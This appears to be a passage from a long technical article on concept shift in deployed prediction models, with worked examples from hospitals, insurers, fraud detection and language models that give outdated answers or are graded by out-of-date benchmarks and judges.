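Both conditions may fail as doctors come to trust the flags. When doctors treat 80% of flagged patients instead of 20%, the number left untreated drops from 800 to 200, and those 200 are probably the ones who looked healthiest at the bedside. Their sepsis rate could fall below 70% for that reason alone. With fewer untreated patients, a real change also takes longer to detect. The method does work on some real data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it raised an alarm about a fixed calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery.

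A hospital could instead keep a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors do not receive the score. These patients' outcomes show what happens without the model's influence, so the hospital can safely retrain the model on them. But the patients lose any benefit from the score, which is hard to justify if the hospital already has good evidence that the score saves lives. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use the model or not, though they acknowledge that such trials are slow and expensive.

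Recording what doctors did in response to each score is less drastic and would expose the change in P(u|X) directly. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that Vaid and colleagues recommended this because most proposed remedies depend on such records. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* says keeping them is often impractical, especially in UK hospitals without the necessary digital systems.

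### Changes in payment rules

Insurers and governments can change which services patients receive without any change in the patients' health. Ji and colleagues, whose scan of US insurance records also found the kidney-formula problem, describe two models affected by such changes. One predicted whether an insured person's records would show an inpatient consultation in the next three months, and the other predicted nursing care over the same period.

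| | Consultation, patients with heart failure | Nursing care, patients recently discharged from a nursing facility |
|---|---|---|
| Years compared | 2018 and 2019 | 2015 and 2016 |
| Share of records with this input | 0.29% and 0.32% | 0.04% and 0.04% |
| Outcome rate with this input | 7.5% and 1.8% | 16% and 55% |
| Outcome rate in all records | 0.52% and 0.35% | 0.35% and 0.89% |
| AUC in the later year, old and new model | 0.741 and 0.760 | 0.931 and 0.944 |

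Ji and colleagues attribute the fall in consultations to a payment change by Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They say it stopped paying for inpatient consultations in March 2018. The consultation rate dropped from 1.3% to 0.4% among patients in Medicare plans but stayed at 0.4% among other patients, which is strong evidence that the payment change caused the fall.

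The model did not receive patients' insurance plans, so it used heart failure partly as a stand-in for Medicare. About 1.8% of Medicare patients had heart failure in their recent records, compared with less than 0.1% of other patients. When Medicare patients stopped having consultations, heart failure lost much of its predictive value. In the formula, U is the insurance plan, and the new rule changed P(Y|X,u) for Medicare patients. Adding the plan to a label-free monitor would not have helped, because the rule affected patients who stayed on the same plan. Once outcomes arrived, however, the plan would have shown exactly where the change took place.

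The outcome was a billing code, so the records do not show whether doctors stopped giving consultations or billed the same work under another code. The difference may not matter to an insurer forecasting payments, but a hospital planning its specialists' time could be badly misled if it took the fall in billing to mean fewer consultations.

The cause of the rise in nursing care is less certain. Ji and colleagues suggest that hospitals facing penalties for readmissions may have sent sicker patients to nursing facilities. If so, P(u|X) changed, where U is how ill a patient was at discharge. Two patients with the same discharge code could then have needed very different amounts of care. Unlike the consultation case, this one has no comparison group unaffected by the penalties.

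In both cases, the inputs that lost or gained predictive value remained about as common as before. Ji and colleagues do not show that the joint distribution of all the models' thousands of inputs stayed the same, so a monitor might still have found unrelated changes in other inputs.

The AUCs also understate the damage. In 2016, 3,456 records showed a recent discharge from a nursing facility. At the old rate, about 550 of them would have been followed by nursing care, but about 1,900 were. The old model's AUC was only 0.012 below the new one's because these patients made up a tiny share of all records and most of them probably already ranked near the top of the old model's predictions.

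Ji and colleagues tried to repair the old models without fully retraining them. They multiplied the predictions for affected patients by the ratio of the new outcome rate to the old one, for example by 0.23 for heart failure. This lowered the consultation model's AUC from 0.741 to 0.712 and left the nursing model's unchanged. Their proof that such a correction works holds only if the overall outcome rate stays the same, but the rate changed in both cases. The correction for heart failure also reduced the scores of patients outside Medicare, whom the new rule did not affect. Using only inputs whose effect had the same direction in both years did even worse, with AUCs of 0.705 for consultation and 0.886 for nursing, because it discarded too much useful information.

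A payment rule normally has a start date, so staff can enter it in the same register as revised definitions, but its effect is harder to predict. When the definition of diabetes changes, staff can relabel old cases by applying the new threshold to past glucose readings. They cannot tell from past insurance claims how doctors will respond to a new payment rule.

### Fraudsters who adapt

Fraudsters respond to a bank's model, unlike diseases, which do not respond to a hospital's. The bank may block a payment that stands out. Tactics that produce ordinary-looking payments succeed more often, so criminals have reason to repeat and copy them. They do not need to know how the model works, because they can see that a tactic has failed when a payment is refused.

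The relationship between inputs and fraud can change a great deal in this way while P(X) barely moves, because fraud is rare. If π is the share of payments that are fraudulent, then

P(X) = (1 − π) · P(X|genuine) + π · P(X|fraud)

If genuine customers behave as before and the fraud rate π stays the same, even a complete change in fraud tactics can alter the probability of any event by at most π. When one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, that limit is 0.1 percentage points. The table gives a hypothetical example with a million payments, in which a model flags every payment that looks unusual.

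| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged payments | 10,000 | 9,200 |
| Frauds among them | 900 | 100 |
| PPV | 9% | 1.1% |
| Frauds among ordinary-looking payments | 100 | 900 |
| Share of frauds flagged | 90% | 10% |

The model used to catch nine frauds in ten and now catches one in ten. The inputs have changed slightly, with 800 payments moving from the unusual group to the ordinary one. If nothing else varied, a monitor covering all million payments could detect this, because chance alone would typically move the number of flagged payments by only about 100. In a window of 10,000 payments, however, the expected number of flags falls from 100 to 92, which is within normal variation. Genuine customers also change their habits around holidays and sales. A 10% swing in their unusual payments would change the number of flags across the million payments by about 900, enough to hide the effect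 of the new fraud or to imitate it. Even a clear drop in unusual payments would be easy to mistake for a fall in fraud.

How closely a fraud can resemble normal activity depends partly on who makes the payment. A thief with a stolen card may use a different device from the owner, shop in different places or buy things the owner never buys. A bank can look for these differences by comparing each payment with the owner's history. The thief can reduce them by imitating the owner better, but usually has only part of the information needed to remove them.

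In a scam, the genuine customer makes the payment, perhaps because someone has persuaded them that a false invoice is real or that their savings need to be moved to a safe account. The customer uses their own phone, enters the right password and passes the security checks, so the signals that expose a stolen card are all normal. A payment to a real builder and a payment to someone posing as one can produce identical records. The hidden variable U is whether the customer has been deceived. If scams become more common among payments of a certain kind, P(u|X) rises, and such a payment is more likely to be fraudulent.

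When the fraud a bank faces shifts from mostly stolen cards to mostly scams, the best inputs to its fraud model may therefore stop being useful. A familiar device is still good evidence that the customer made the payment, but no longer that the payment is safe, because a scammer may have tricked the customer into making it.

New tactics do leave traces when the fraud requires something genuine customers rarely do. A scam may need the victim to pay a new recipient, send an unusually large sum or empty a savings account. Criminals can avoid some of these signs only by taking less money or working more slowly. A tactic that spreads quickly may also cause a sudden rise in one type of payment. These are changes in P(X), which input monitors can help detect.

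Other traces appear only when a bank looks at several payments together. Suppose forty unrelated customers each send a modest sum to the same new account in one week. Each payment may be ordinary for the person who made it, so a model that scores payments one at a time can't detect the pattern. The receiving bank could see all forty payments, and if it shared that information, the sending banks could add the recipient's recent history to their models' inputs. They could then detect the change without waiting for customers to report fraud, at least until the criminals spread the money across more accounts.

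## Language models and questions whose right answer changes

Language models also go out of date while their inputs look the same. Someone who asks for the name of PayPal's chief executive types the same words every year, but the right answer used to be Alex Chriss and has been Enrique Lores since 1 March 2026. Here X is the text of the question, Y is the answer that is correct when the user asks it, and f(X) is the model's answer. When a new chief executive takes over, all the probability in P(Y|X) moves from the old name to the new one. The same happens when a regulator revises a drug label, a court overturns a precedent or a programmer renames a function in a software library.

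A model without access to new information keeps answering "Alex Chriss" as confidently as before. The earlier proof about signals computed from inputs shows that the error cannot be detected from the log of questions and answers.

In practice the inputs may change a little. News of a new chief executive at PayPal may prompt a burst of questions about the company, though a new clause in a drug label probably won't prompt many about the drug. Some systems also add today's date to each question. With the date included in X, P(Y|X) is fixed, because the right answer to "Who was PayPal's chief executive on 8 August 2026?" never changes. The passing of time is then a covariate shift. This does not help with monitoring, because a monitor would detect a new date every day whether or not any answer had changed. Importance weighting also fails, because no old labelled case has a new date.

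### Changed answers and new questions

Questions about new events are easier to notice, because they bring new names and dates into the inputs. They often change the model's outputs too. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) put 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 to a range of models and told them to admit when they did not know. One question was who had been shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. xAI's Grok-4 declined to answer 6.5% of the questions about events before around the end of 2024, and 77% of those about later events. An operator could count such refusals without labels.

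Declining to answer is a weaker signal in models that tend to guess. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% of questions about events after its knowledge ended. Even a cautious model is unlikely to decline a question about a changed fact, because its training data contain an answer that was once correct. Tests built on new events can therefore show roughly when a model's knowledge ends, but not how often it gives outdated answers.

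### Why one model has several cutoff dates

Developers usually state a training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data include little or no material. Researchers can check it by plotting accuracy against the month when each fact became public. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this with 9,000 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and US finance. They looked for the month when accuracy stopped falling and settled at a lower level. Pęzik and colleagues looked for sudden drops instead.

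| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |

A single cutoff date can be misleading even where the two dates agree. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its cutoff. Its measured cutoff also varied by topic. It was March 2026 for market movements, June for industries and supply chains, and August for economic policy.

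*Dated Data* (2024) measured how well a model predicted successive versions of the same document, and took the date of the best-predicted version as the model's effective cutoff for that source. It identified two reasons why the effective cutoff can differ from the stated one. Training sets contain many near-copies of old documents that developers failed to remove, and newer collections of web pages include a lot of old material. A model with a stated cutoff of 2023 might therefore give tax advice based on the rules of 2022.

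Old answers can also outnumber new ones simply because they were correct for longer. Suppose a chief executive serves for eight years and leaves three months before the training cutoff. If writers produce 1,000 pages a year naming the current chief executive, the training data will contain 8,000 pages with the old name and 250 with the new one. A model trained to predict text may then be more likely to produce the old name, even though the change came before the cutoff. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports possible examples. Llama-2, for which the paper uses a cutoff of September 2022, named Toshiba as the owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, although Sharp already owned it.

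Language models also make errors about recent changes in medicine. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested 12 models on 87 reversals of medical advice, such as the withdrawal of routine beta-blockers after some heart attacks. All 12 were nearly perfect on reversals that predated their training by years. On recent ones, accuracy fell to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, 76% for GPT-4o and 61% for a small Qwen model. The two groups contained different questions, so the recent ones may also have been harder.

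### Confidence in outdated answers

If models were less sure of outdated answers, an operator could use low confidence as a warning. Elbadry and colleagues tested this with 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners. They used Wikidata, a public database that records when each person or company held a position, to find which answers had changed between a model's cutoff and April 2026. They measured how well various signals separated changed facts from unchanged ones in six models. The AUCs for confidence, entropy and similar signals, averaged over the models, were between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

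We should expect this because, on the day training ends, a model may have equally good evidence about two office-holders, one of whom will resign the next month. The models in this test were small and had cutoffs no later than June 2024, but a larger model would also lack information about events after its cutoff.

Elbadry and colleagues found a better signal inside the models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal activations, using labels that showed which facts had changed. The probe's AUC was between 0.80 and 0.93 on facts left out of its training.

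This is consistent with the proof, even though the activations depend only on the question and a fixed model, because the probe was trained with labels from after the cutoff. From those labels it learned what kinds of fact had tended to change by April 2026. It gives the same question the same score the day before a resignation and the day after, so it can forecast which answers are likely to be out of date but cannot detect a particular change.

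A simpler forecast uses only how often a position has changed hands. If changes occur at random, ρ times a year on average, the chance of at least one change in t years is 1 − e^(−ρt). For a position that changes hands every four years on average, ρ is 0.25, so a two-year-old answer has a 39% chance of being wrong. This formula had an AUC of 0.71 on facts that had changed before the cutoff, compared with 0.905 for the probe.

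Such forecasts can help an operator decide which answers to look up. In a simulation by Elbadry and colleagues, checking the 20% of questions with the highest probe scores found 63% of the outdated answers. Choosing the same number of questions with the formula found 49%, and choosing them by entropy found 45%. A random check of that size would find about 20%, so entropy helps somewhat in finding wrong answers even though it barely separates changed facts from unchanged ones.

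A language model's reports about what it knows are not a reliable guide to its knowledge. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that GPT-5 answered 76% of a set of financial questions correctly but reported knowing only 38% of the facts. Two Qwen models did little better than chance throughout, yet continued to report knowledge of events up to 2024.

### What web search repairs

A model that searches the web receives recent information about Y, which the earlier proof excluded. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, measured how much this helps. They collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, including footballers' clubs, company results and drug labels. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether claims containing either the old or the new value were accurate. When it gave a verdict, Luna was right 55.7% of the time without search, barely better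 than guessing, and 97.5% with search.

Most of the remaining errors arose when models relied on snippets, the short extracts shown in search results. In the PayPal case, Luna ran one search in August 2026 and opened none of the 18 results. It wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was chief executive, citing an old article on PayPal's website.

Walters and colleagues also gave Luna and six open-weight set-ups identical search results. Answers based on snippets alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Harder questions could explain part of that gap, but a further test suggests that reading the page matters. With search results to choose from, Google's Gemma gave outdated answers on 14 of 50 claims about athletes' clubs. When the researchers put the right page in the prompt, it gave none. A smaller Qwen model improved less, from 16 errors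 in 49 to 8.

The search results often conflict. For the sports questions, 72% of result lists included a snippet with the new club, and 70% included one with the old club. *HoH* (2025) likewise found that retrieval systems returned outdated passages more than half the time, and that outdated passages harmed answers more than irrelevant ones did.

An outdated document can lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Ahmed and colleagues gave models one outdated document on questions they had already answered correctly. Llama changed 30% of its correct answers and Qwen changed 37% when they weren't told to trust the document. When they were told to follow it, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after being given one outdated document.

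Dates on documents helped little. Another 50 cases kept the document the same and changed only the date of the question, so that the advice was either still valid or already withdrawn, and the models rarely adjusted their answers. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in at least 47. But someone has to know that the advice has been withdrawn to add that statement, so it is a form of outcome label.

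Giving a model the new text is not always enough either. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old recommendation and the updated guideline for 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%. However, 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct, so some of the shortfall came from omissions that did not make the advice wrong.

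#### When the request does not mention the changed fact

A model may also fail to search because the user's request gives no hint that anything has changed. The computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. A model with web search will almost certainly find this out if someone asks whether he is alive, but if they ask which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword for a book, it may suggest him without checking that he is alive.

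*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) compared these two kinds of request in eight models. With the models' own search tools and a high reasoning setting, accuracy about deaths was typically 27.5 percentage points lower when the request did not mention the person's status. The typical gap for people who had left office was 15 points. GPT-5.4 did much better than most, with its accuracy about deaths falling only from 100% to 92%. The paper included only requests for which the model had always recommended the person when search was off, so ordinary requests should fail less often.

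Phukan and colleagues gave every model the same search tool. In nearly every set-up, at least 75% of the failures involving deaths occurred because the model ran no search that could have revealed the death. A higher reasoning setting helped mainly because the models then searched more.

Operators could use search to monitor for changed answers by running a fixed list of common questions every week, with search on and off, and having a person check any answers that differ. This would find some changes that the model's unaided answers cannot reveal, but it would miss any that don't appear in the search results.

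### When the test set is out of date

Operators often test a model on a fixed set of questions with stored reference answers. These answers are outcome labels from the time they were recorded. If neither the model nor the test set changes, then apart from any randomness in the model's replies, the score stays the same even when the right answers have changed.

Scoring against outdated answers can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the right answers to 200 of them have changed since someone wrote it. Two models each get 720 of the other 800 right. On the changed questions, Model A gives the old answer to all 200, while Model B gives the new answer to 150 and the old answer to 50.

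| | Score with stored answers | Score with rechecked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 72% |
| Model B | 77% | 87% |

The stored answers are out of date, so Model A gains marks for matching them and Model B loses marks for giving current answers. A company that chose between them on this test would pick the worse model.

Popular test sets contain outdated answers. The SelfAware set, published in 2023, still lists China as the most populous country, though India has since overtaken it. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five test sets. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers differed from the search results.

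Those figures are probably too high. The 64% comes from BoolQ, whose questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random answers would disagree with the stored ones only about half the time. When people checked a sample, about one in ten of the answers from the search did not match the retrieved evidence. Jiang and colleagues also estimate that on one test set, GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer but was marked wrong on 24% of the time-sensitive questions. That would mean it gave the current answer to almost every question whose answer had changed, which is unlikely. The comparison may have counted differences in wording as differences in fact.

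#### Rechecking dated answers

Two earlier tests, TempLAMA and StreamingQA, used questions tied to dates. According to Phukan and colleagues, annotators rechecked the answers in a third, FreshQA, every week.

Test designers now have two main options. One is to put a date in each question, as in *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test for financial research agents. The answer to a dated question stays correct, but after a few years the test measures knowledge of history. *FrontierFinance* therefore suggests periodically updating the questions with newer dates. The other option is to keep the question as users ask it and recheck the answer. The reference answer then needs a source, the date of the last check and, where possible, the date the answer took effect.

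*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) ties each of its 1,913 labels to the date when annotators gathered the evidence. The date makes clear what each label means, but it does not guarantee that a model will answer for that date, since only some of the six models tested responded to a stated date.

Rechecking every answer each week takes a lot of work, so a team could use the formula above to start with facts that change often. It should not ignore rare changes, because a single death or withdrawn drug can invalidate many answers. If the team keeps the old answer whenever one changes, graders can tell outdated answers from invented ones.

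### Judge models with the same old knowledge

Many teams use a second language model, called a judge, to grade answers. If the judge has no reference answer and no search tool, it relies on its own training data. A judge trained at about the same time as the model under test will probably accept "Alex Chriss" too, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the answer is current.

A judge has to decide whether a claim is accurate, and the claim checks by Walters and colleagues show how badly this can work. Without search, the seven set-ups were right between 46% and 58% of the time on facts that had changed. A newer judge would catch changes from before its own cutoff, but not later ones.

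Giving the judge a current reference answer helps, though some judges override it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references in four question sets with other answers and told 13 judges to grade against the replacements. GPT-4o's grading accuracy on FreshQA questions fell from 97% to 64% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and from 98% to 90% when it was a plausible alternative. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 2.4 points with random replacements and 0.3 with plausible ones.

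The results for plausible replacements are the better guide to real changes, because a new chief executive or drug dose is usually plausible. Judges also accepted replacements more often when the question was about something that changes quickly. Stronger instructions reduced but did not eliminate GPT-4o's errors, so a team using an older judge may still need a few human grades to correct for its mistakes.

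A judge can also rely too heavily on its reference material. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges detected when an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. They gave the judges the titles, dates and summaries of both documents and, in some tests, a line from a record of replacements. For 24 of the outdated citations, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

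| Judge | Outdated citations caught without the record | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A warning that the record might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. The warning also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. A team that maintains a list of changed answers should therefore tell the judge that the list may have gaps, and have a person check the answers the judge flags.

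## How often the relationship changes, and by how much

A hospital or bank that uses a predictive model needs to know how likely P(Y|X) is to change, and how much accuracy the model could lose if it does. Several research groups have studied both questions using large collections of prediction tasks. The inputs usually change at the same time as P(Y|X), so the researchers needed a way to separate the effects of the two changes.

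### Dividing a drop in accuracy

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduced distribution shift decomposition (DISDE), which compares a model's old and new error rates on the kinds of input that are common in both periods.

In the two-group model from the first section, 20% of patients start in the high group, and the model is wrong about 40% of them and 10% of the others. Suppose the high group later grows to 40% of patients and its event rate falls from 60% to 45%. The model still flags everyone in the group, so it is now wrong about 55% of them. Its overall error rate rises from 16% to 28%, so its accuracy falls by 12 percentage points.

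DISDE splits those 12 points by building a shared mix of patients. If an input has frequency p in the old period and q in the new one, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to pq/(p + q). This weight is large for inputs common in both periods and close to zero for inputs rare in either. Here, the high group makes up 28% of the shared mix.

| Error rates | Mix of patients | Overall error | Increase | Cause |
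|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old (20% high group) | 16.0% | | |
| Old | Shared (28%) | 18.4% | 2.4 points | Inputs |
| New | Shared (28%) | 22.6% | 4.2 points | P(Y\|X) |
| New | New (40%) | 28.0% | 5.4 points | Inputs |

The change in P(Y|X) accounts for 4.2 of the 12 points, or 35%. The other 7.8 points come from the growth of the high group, whose outcomes are harder to predict.

A real model has too many possible inputs for an analyst to list their frequencies. The analyst instead trains a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and gives the most weight to cases that could plausibly have come from the other period. Training this classifier requires only inputs, but calculating the error rates requires outcomes from both periods. An analyst can therefore use DISDE to explain a measured drop in performance, but not to detect one without outcome labels.

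If the inputs are stable, the old, new and shared mixes are identical, and DISDE attributes the whole drop to P(Y|X). If the inputs shift, the result depends on which mix is used. In the example, the error rate in the high group rises by 15 points. This adds 3 points to the overall error under the old mix, 4.2 under the shared mix and 6 under the new mix, so the share of the drop due to P(Y|X) could be 25%, 35% or 50%. Cai and colleagues found that their broad conclusions were similar under several definitions of the shared mix, but a claim that P(Y|X) caused more than half of a drop can still depend on the definition.

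DISDE also measures how much a change in P(Y|X) reduces one model's accuracy, not how large the change is, so it misses changes whose effects on accuracy cancel out.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on drops in performance whose causes they knew. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, and deliberately left out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the drop to a change in P(Y|X). When they added education to the inputs and retrained the model on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. DISDE correctly attributed most of that drop to a change in the inputs.

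### Differences between places

The broadest use of DISDE is a benchmark called WhyShift, which Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built from US census data and traffic records. They highlighted seven comparisons:

| Training data and new data | What the model predicts | Drop in accuracy | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 points | 100% |
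| California to Puerto Rico | Income of $50,000 or more | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Recent change of address | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 points | 62% |
| California to Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 points | 60% |
| New York State, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Mostly younger to mostly older Californians | Income of $50,000 or more | 11.2 points | 0% |

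The researchers created the last comparison artificially, by changing the mix of ages. They chose the others to illustrate a range of shifts, so the table does not show which shifts are typical.

Across the wider benchmark, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) attribute most drops of more than 8 points mainly to changes in P(Y|X), but the exact share is unclear. Their 2023 conference paper gives it as 80% in one place and 87.2% in another. The paper also gives 169 as both the total number of pairs compared and the number with drops above 8 points. The first use is probably correct, because the natural comparisons have exactly 169 possible targets, including New York in 2017, where the drop was only 6.4 points. No whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2%, so that percentage must refer to a smaller group. The abstract of the latest revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (August 2025), reports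 172 pairs from eight datasets. It describes changes in P(Y|X) as the most prevalent kind of shift but gives no percentage, so "most" is safer than either earlier figure.

A bigger problem for monitoring is that nearly all of these pairs compare places, while a hospital's model usually stays in the same hospital as time passes. At most three of the 169 pairs compare different years. In the one that Liu and colleagues highlight, the change in P(Y|X) lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points over seven years. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger follow-up that covers 7,650 pairs, but all of them compare one US state with another.

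WhyShift is still good evidence that P(Y|X) can differ greatly between similar-looking populations. White men make up 33% of the people in its California income data and 35% in its Puerto Rico data, and the shares of other race and sex groups are also fairly close. But 41% of the Californians earn $50,000 or more, compared with 11% of the Puerto Ricans.

#### Adding English proficiency

Liu and colleagues suspected that the income model was missing an important input, so they looked for the people whose chance of a high income differed most between California and Puerto Rico after accounting for the model's existing inputs. Many were college graduates in fields such as management, finance, law and education. These jobs usually require good communication skills, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. The researchers therefore added each person's English proficiency from the census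 survey to the model's inputs, which reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

English proficiency may therefore be a hidden variable of the kind described earlier, but the result does not prove that language skills cause the difference in income. Poor English may also improve the model's predictions by identifying people who live in a place with lower wages. Adding the input made no significant difference when the researchers applied the California model to South Dakota, so an input that helps with one shift may not help with another.

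#### Choosing a model by its old accuracy

A change in P(Y|X) can also make old test results a poor basis for choosing a model. Liu and colleagues trained 22 types of model with 200 settings each and compared each model's accuracy on the old data with its accuracy on the new data. When only the mix of ages changed, a linear fit between the two had an R² of 0.84. Between California and Puerto Rico, the R² was 0.19, and the models that did best in California were often not the best in Puerto Rico.

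### Changes from one year to the next

The insurance study by Ji and colleagues, which supplied the earlier examples of kidney formulas and payment rules, is a better guide to changes over time. They examined 242 outcomes (diagnoses, laboratory results and procedures) between 2015 and 2020. Each combination of outcome and year counted as one task, which gave 1,010 tasks.

For each task, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on the current year. They counted a shift if the new model's AUC was more than 0.01 higher and the difference was statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

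Ji and colleagues did not look simply for a fall in the old model's AUC, because a year's cases may be harder for every model to predict, in which case retraining would not help. This happened with a blood-clotting test in 2018. With colonoscopies in 2020, the old model's AUC rose, but a new model did much better still. Looking only for a fall in AUC flagged 72 tasks, of which only 37 were among the 98 that met Ji and colleagues' definition.

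Those 98 tasks are 9.7% of the total, and 62 of them were in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each outcome had one task that year, so the new model was better for about 26% of outcomes. In earlier years, it was better in 36 of 768 tasks, or 4.7%. Of those 36 tasks, 32 involved laboratory results, some of which were affected by the same change of kidney formula.

The inputs also changed in 2020, so a label-free monitor would have had many changes to detect. Ji and colleagues found 781 inputs that were significantly more or less common than in 2019, with fewer visits to doctors' offices and more telemedicine.

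The 9.7% figure is only an indirect estimate of how often P(Y|X) changes. It may be too high, because a new model can also do better when only the inputs have changed, for example if a simple model fits the newly common patients badly. It may also be too low, because the AUC misses changes that leave the ranking of patients intact.

#### The 93% figure

Ji and colleagues also report that 93.0% of the tasks had at least one subgroup affected by a shift. To find these subgroups, they marked the cases where the old model had a larger error than the new one, then trained a decision tree to recognise such cases. They tested the resulting subgroup on held-out data, which guards against patterns that exist only in the training sample.

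However, the tree could define a subgroup by the outcome as well as the inputs. Ji and colleagues allowed this so that they could find groups such as people aged 45 to 50 whose cancers doctors detected because screening now began at 45. But using the outcome can also produce a subgroup when nothing has changed.

Suppose groups A and B both have a 10% risk in both years. The old model gives everyone a score of 10%. Because of chance variation in its training data, the new model gives A 11% and B 9%. The new model has smaller errors for people in A who have the outcome and people in B who do not, so the search selects exactly those people. Within this subgroup, the new model ranks everyone who has the outcome above everyone who does not, so its AUC is 1, while the old model's is 0.5. Fresh data would give the same result, because the scores and the rule for choosing the subgroup are fixed.

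The number of subgroups that arose in this way is unknown. Running the same search on two random halves of a single year's data would be one way to find out, because any "shift" it found there would be a false alarm. Until then, the 93% is weak evidence about how many tasks really changed.

### A model for five million veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a model called Care Assessment Needs (CAN) to estimate each patient's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied one version of it to more than five million veterans a year. The study used scores from each December and outcomes up to the following March, and treated the top tenth of scores as high risk.

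| Scores from | Average predicted risk | Actual rate | PPV among the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.7% | 3.76% | 18.3% |
| December 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% | 18.4% |
| December 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% | 15.7% |
| December 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% | 14.3% |

The average score was the same in 2020 as in 2016, although the actual rate had fallen by about a fifth. The number of flags would not have shown the fall either, because the model always flags a tenth of patients. Even accuracy, which requires outcomes, was 89.9% in both years, and the AUC was stable.

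In the published counts, risk fell by 22% among flagged veterans and by 21% among the others (from about 2.2% to 1.7%). Because both fell by similar proportions, the model still separated high-risk from low-risk patients about as well as before, but its estimates were too high. Ji and colleagues' AUC test would probably miss this kind of change.

Kolla and colleagues estimate that the rise in the false positive rate added 18,288 false alarms in 2020 compared with 2016. Some Veterans Affairs offices track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care. Among flagged veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69% between 2018 and 2020.

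CAN is a mixed case because its inputs changed too. Kolla and colleagues identified 19 inputs with pronounced shifts between 2016 and 2020, including hospital admissions, telephone consultations and blood pressure readings. Most of these shifts occurred between 2019 and 2020. Diagnoses and prescriptions stayed close to their earlier levels. A monitor that checked each input, not just the average score, would probably have raised an alarm.

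The changed inputs do not seem to explain the fall in PPV, because performance deteriorated just as much when the researchers retrained the model on 2016 data without those inputs. The average prediction also matched the actual rate in 2016 but not in 2020. If only the inputs had changed, and the model had been right about every type of patient, the two would still have matched. P(Y|X) therefore probably changed, perhaps because people avoided hospitals during the pandemic. Kolla and colleagues did not measure that change directly, so the model may instead have been inaccurate for types of patient who became more common.

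The scores from December 2019 may be closer to an example of concept shift with stable inputs. The hospitals recorded the inputs before the pandemic reached the United States, and the average score, age and number of illnesses were almost the same as a year earlier. Yet the rate of hospitalisation or death over the next 90 days was a fifth lower. The pandemic affected only the last few weeks of that period, so it may not explain the whole fall. The study did not test whether the full set of inputs had changed between December 2018 and December 2019.

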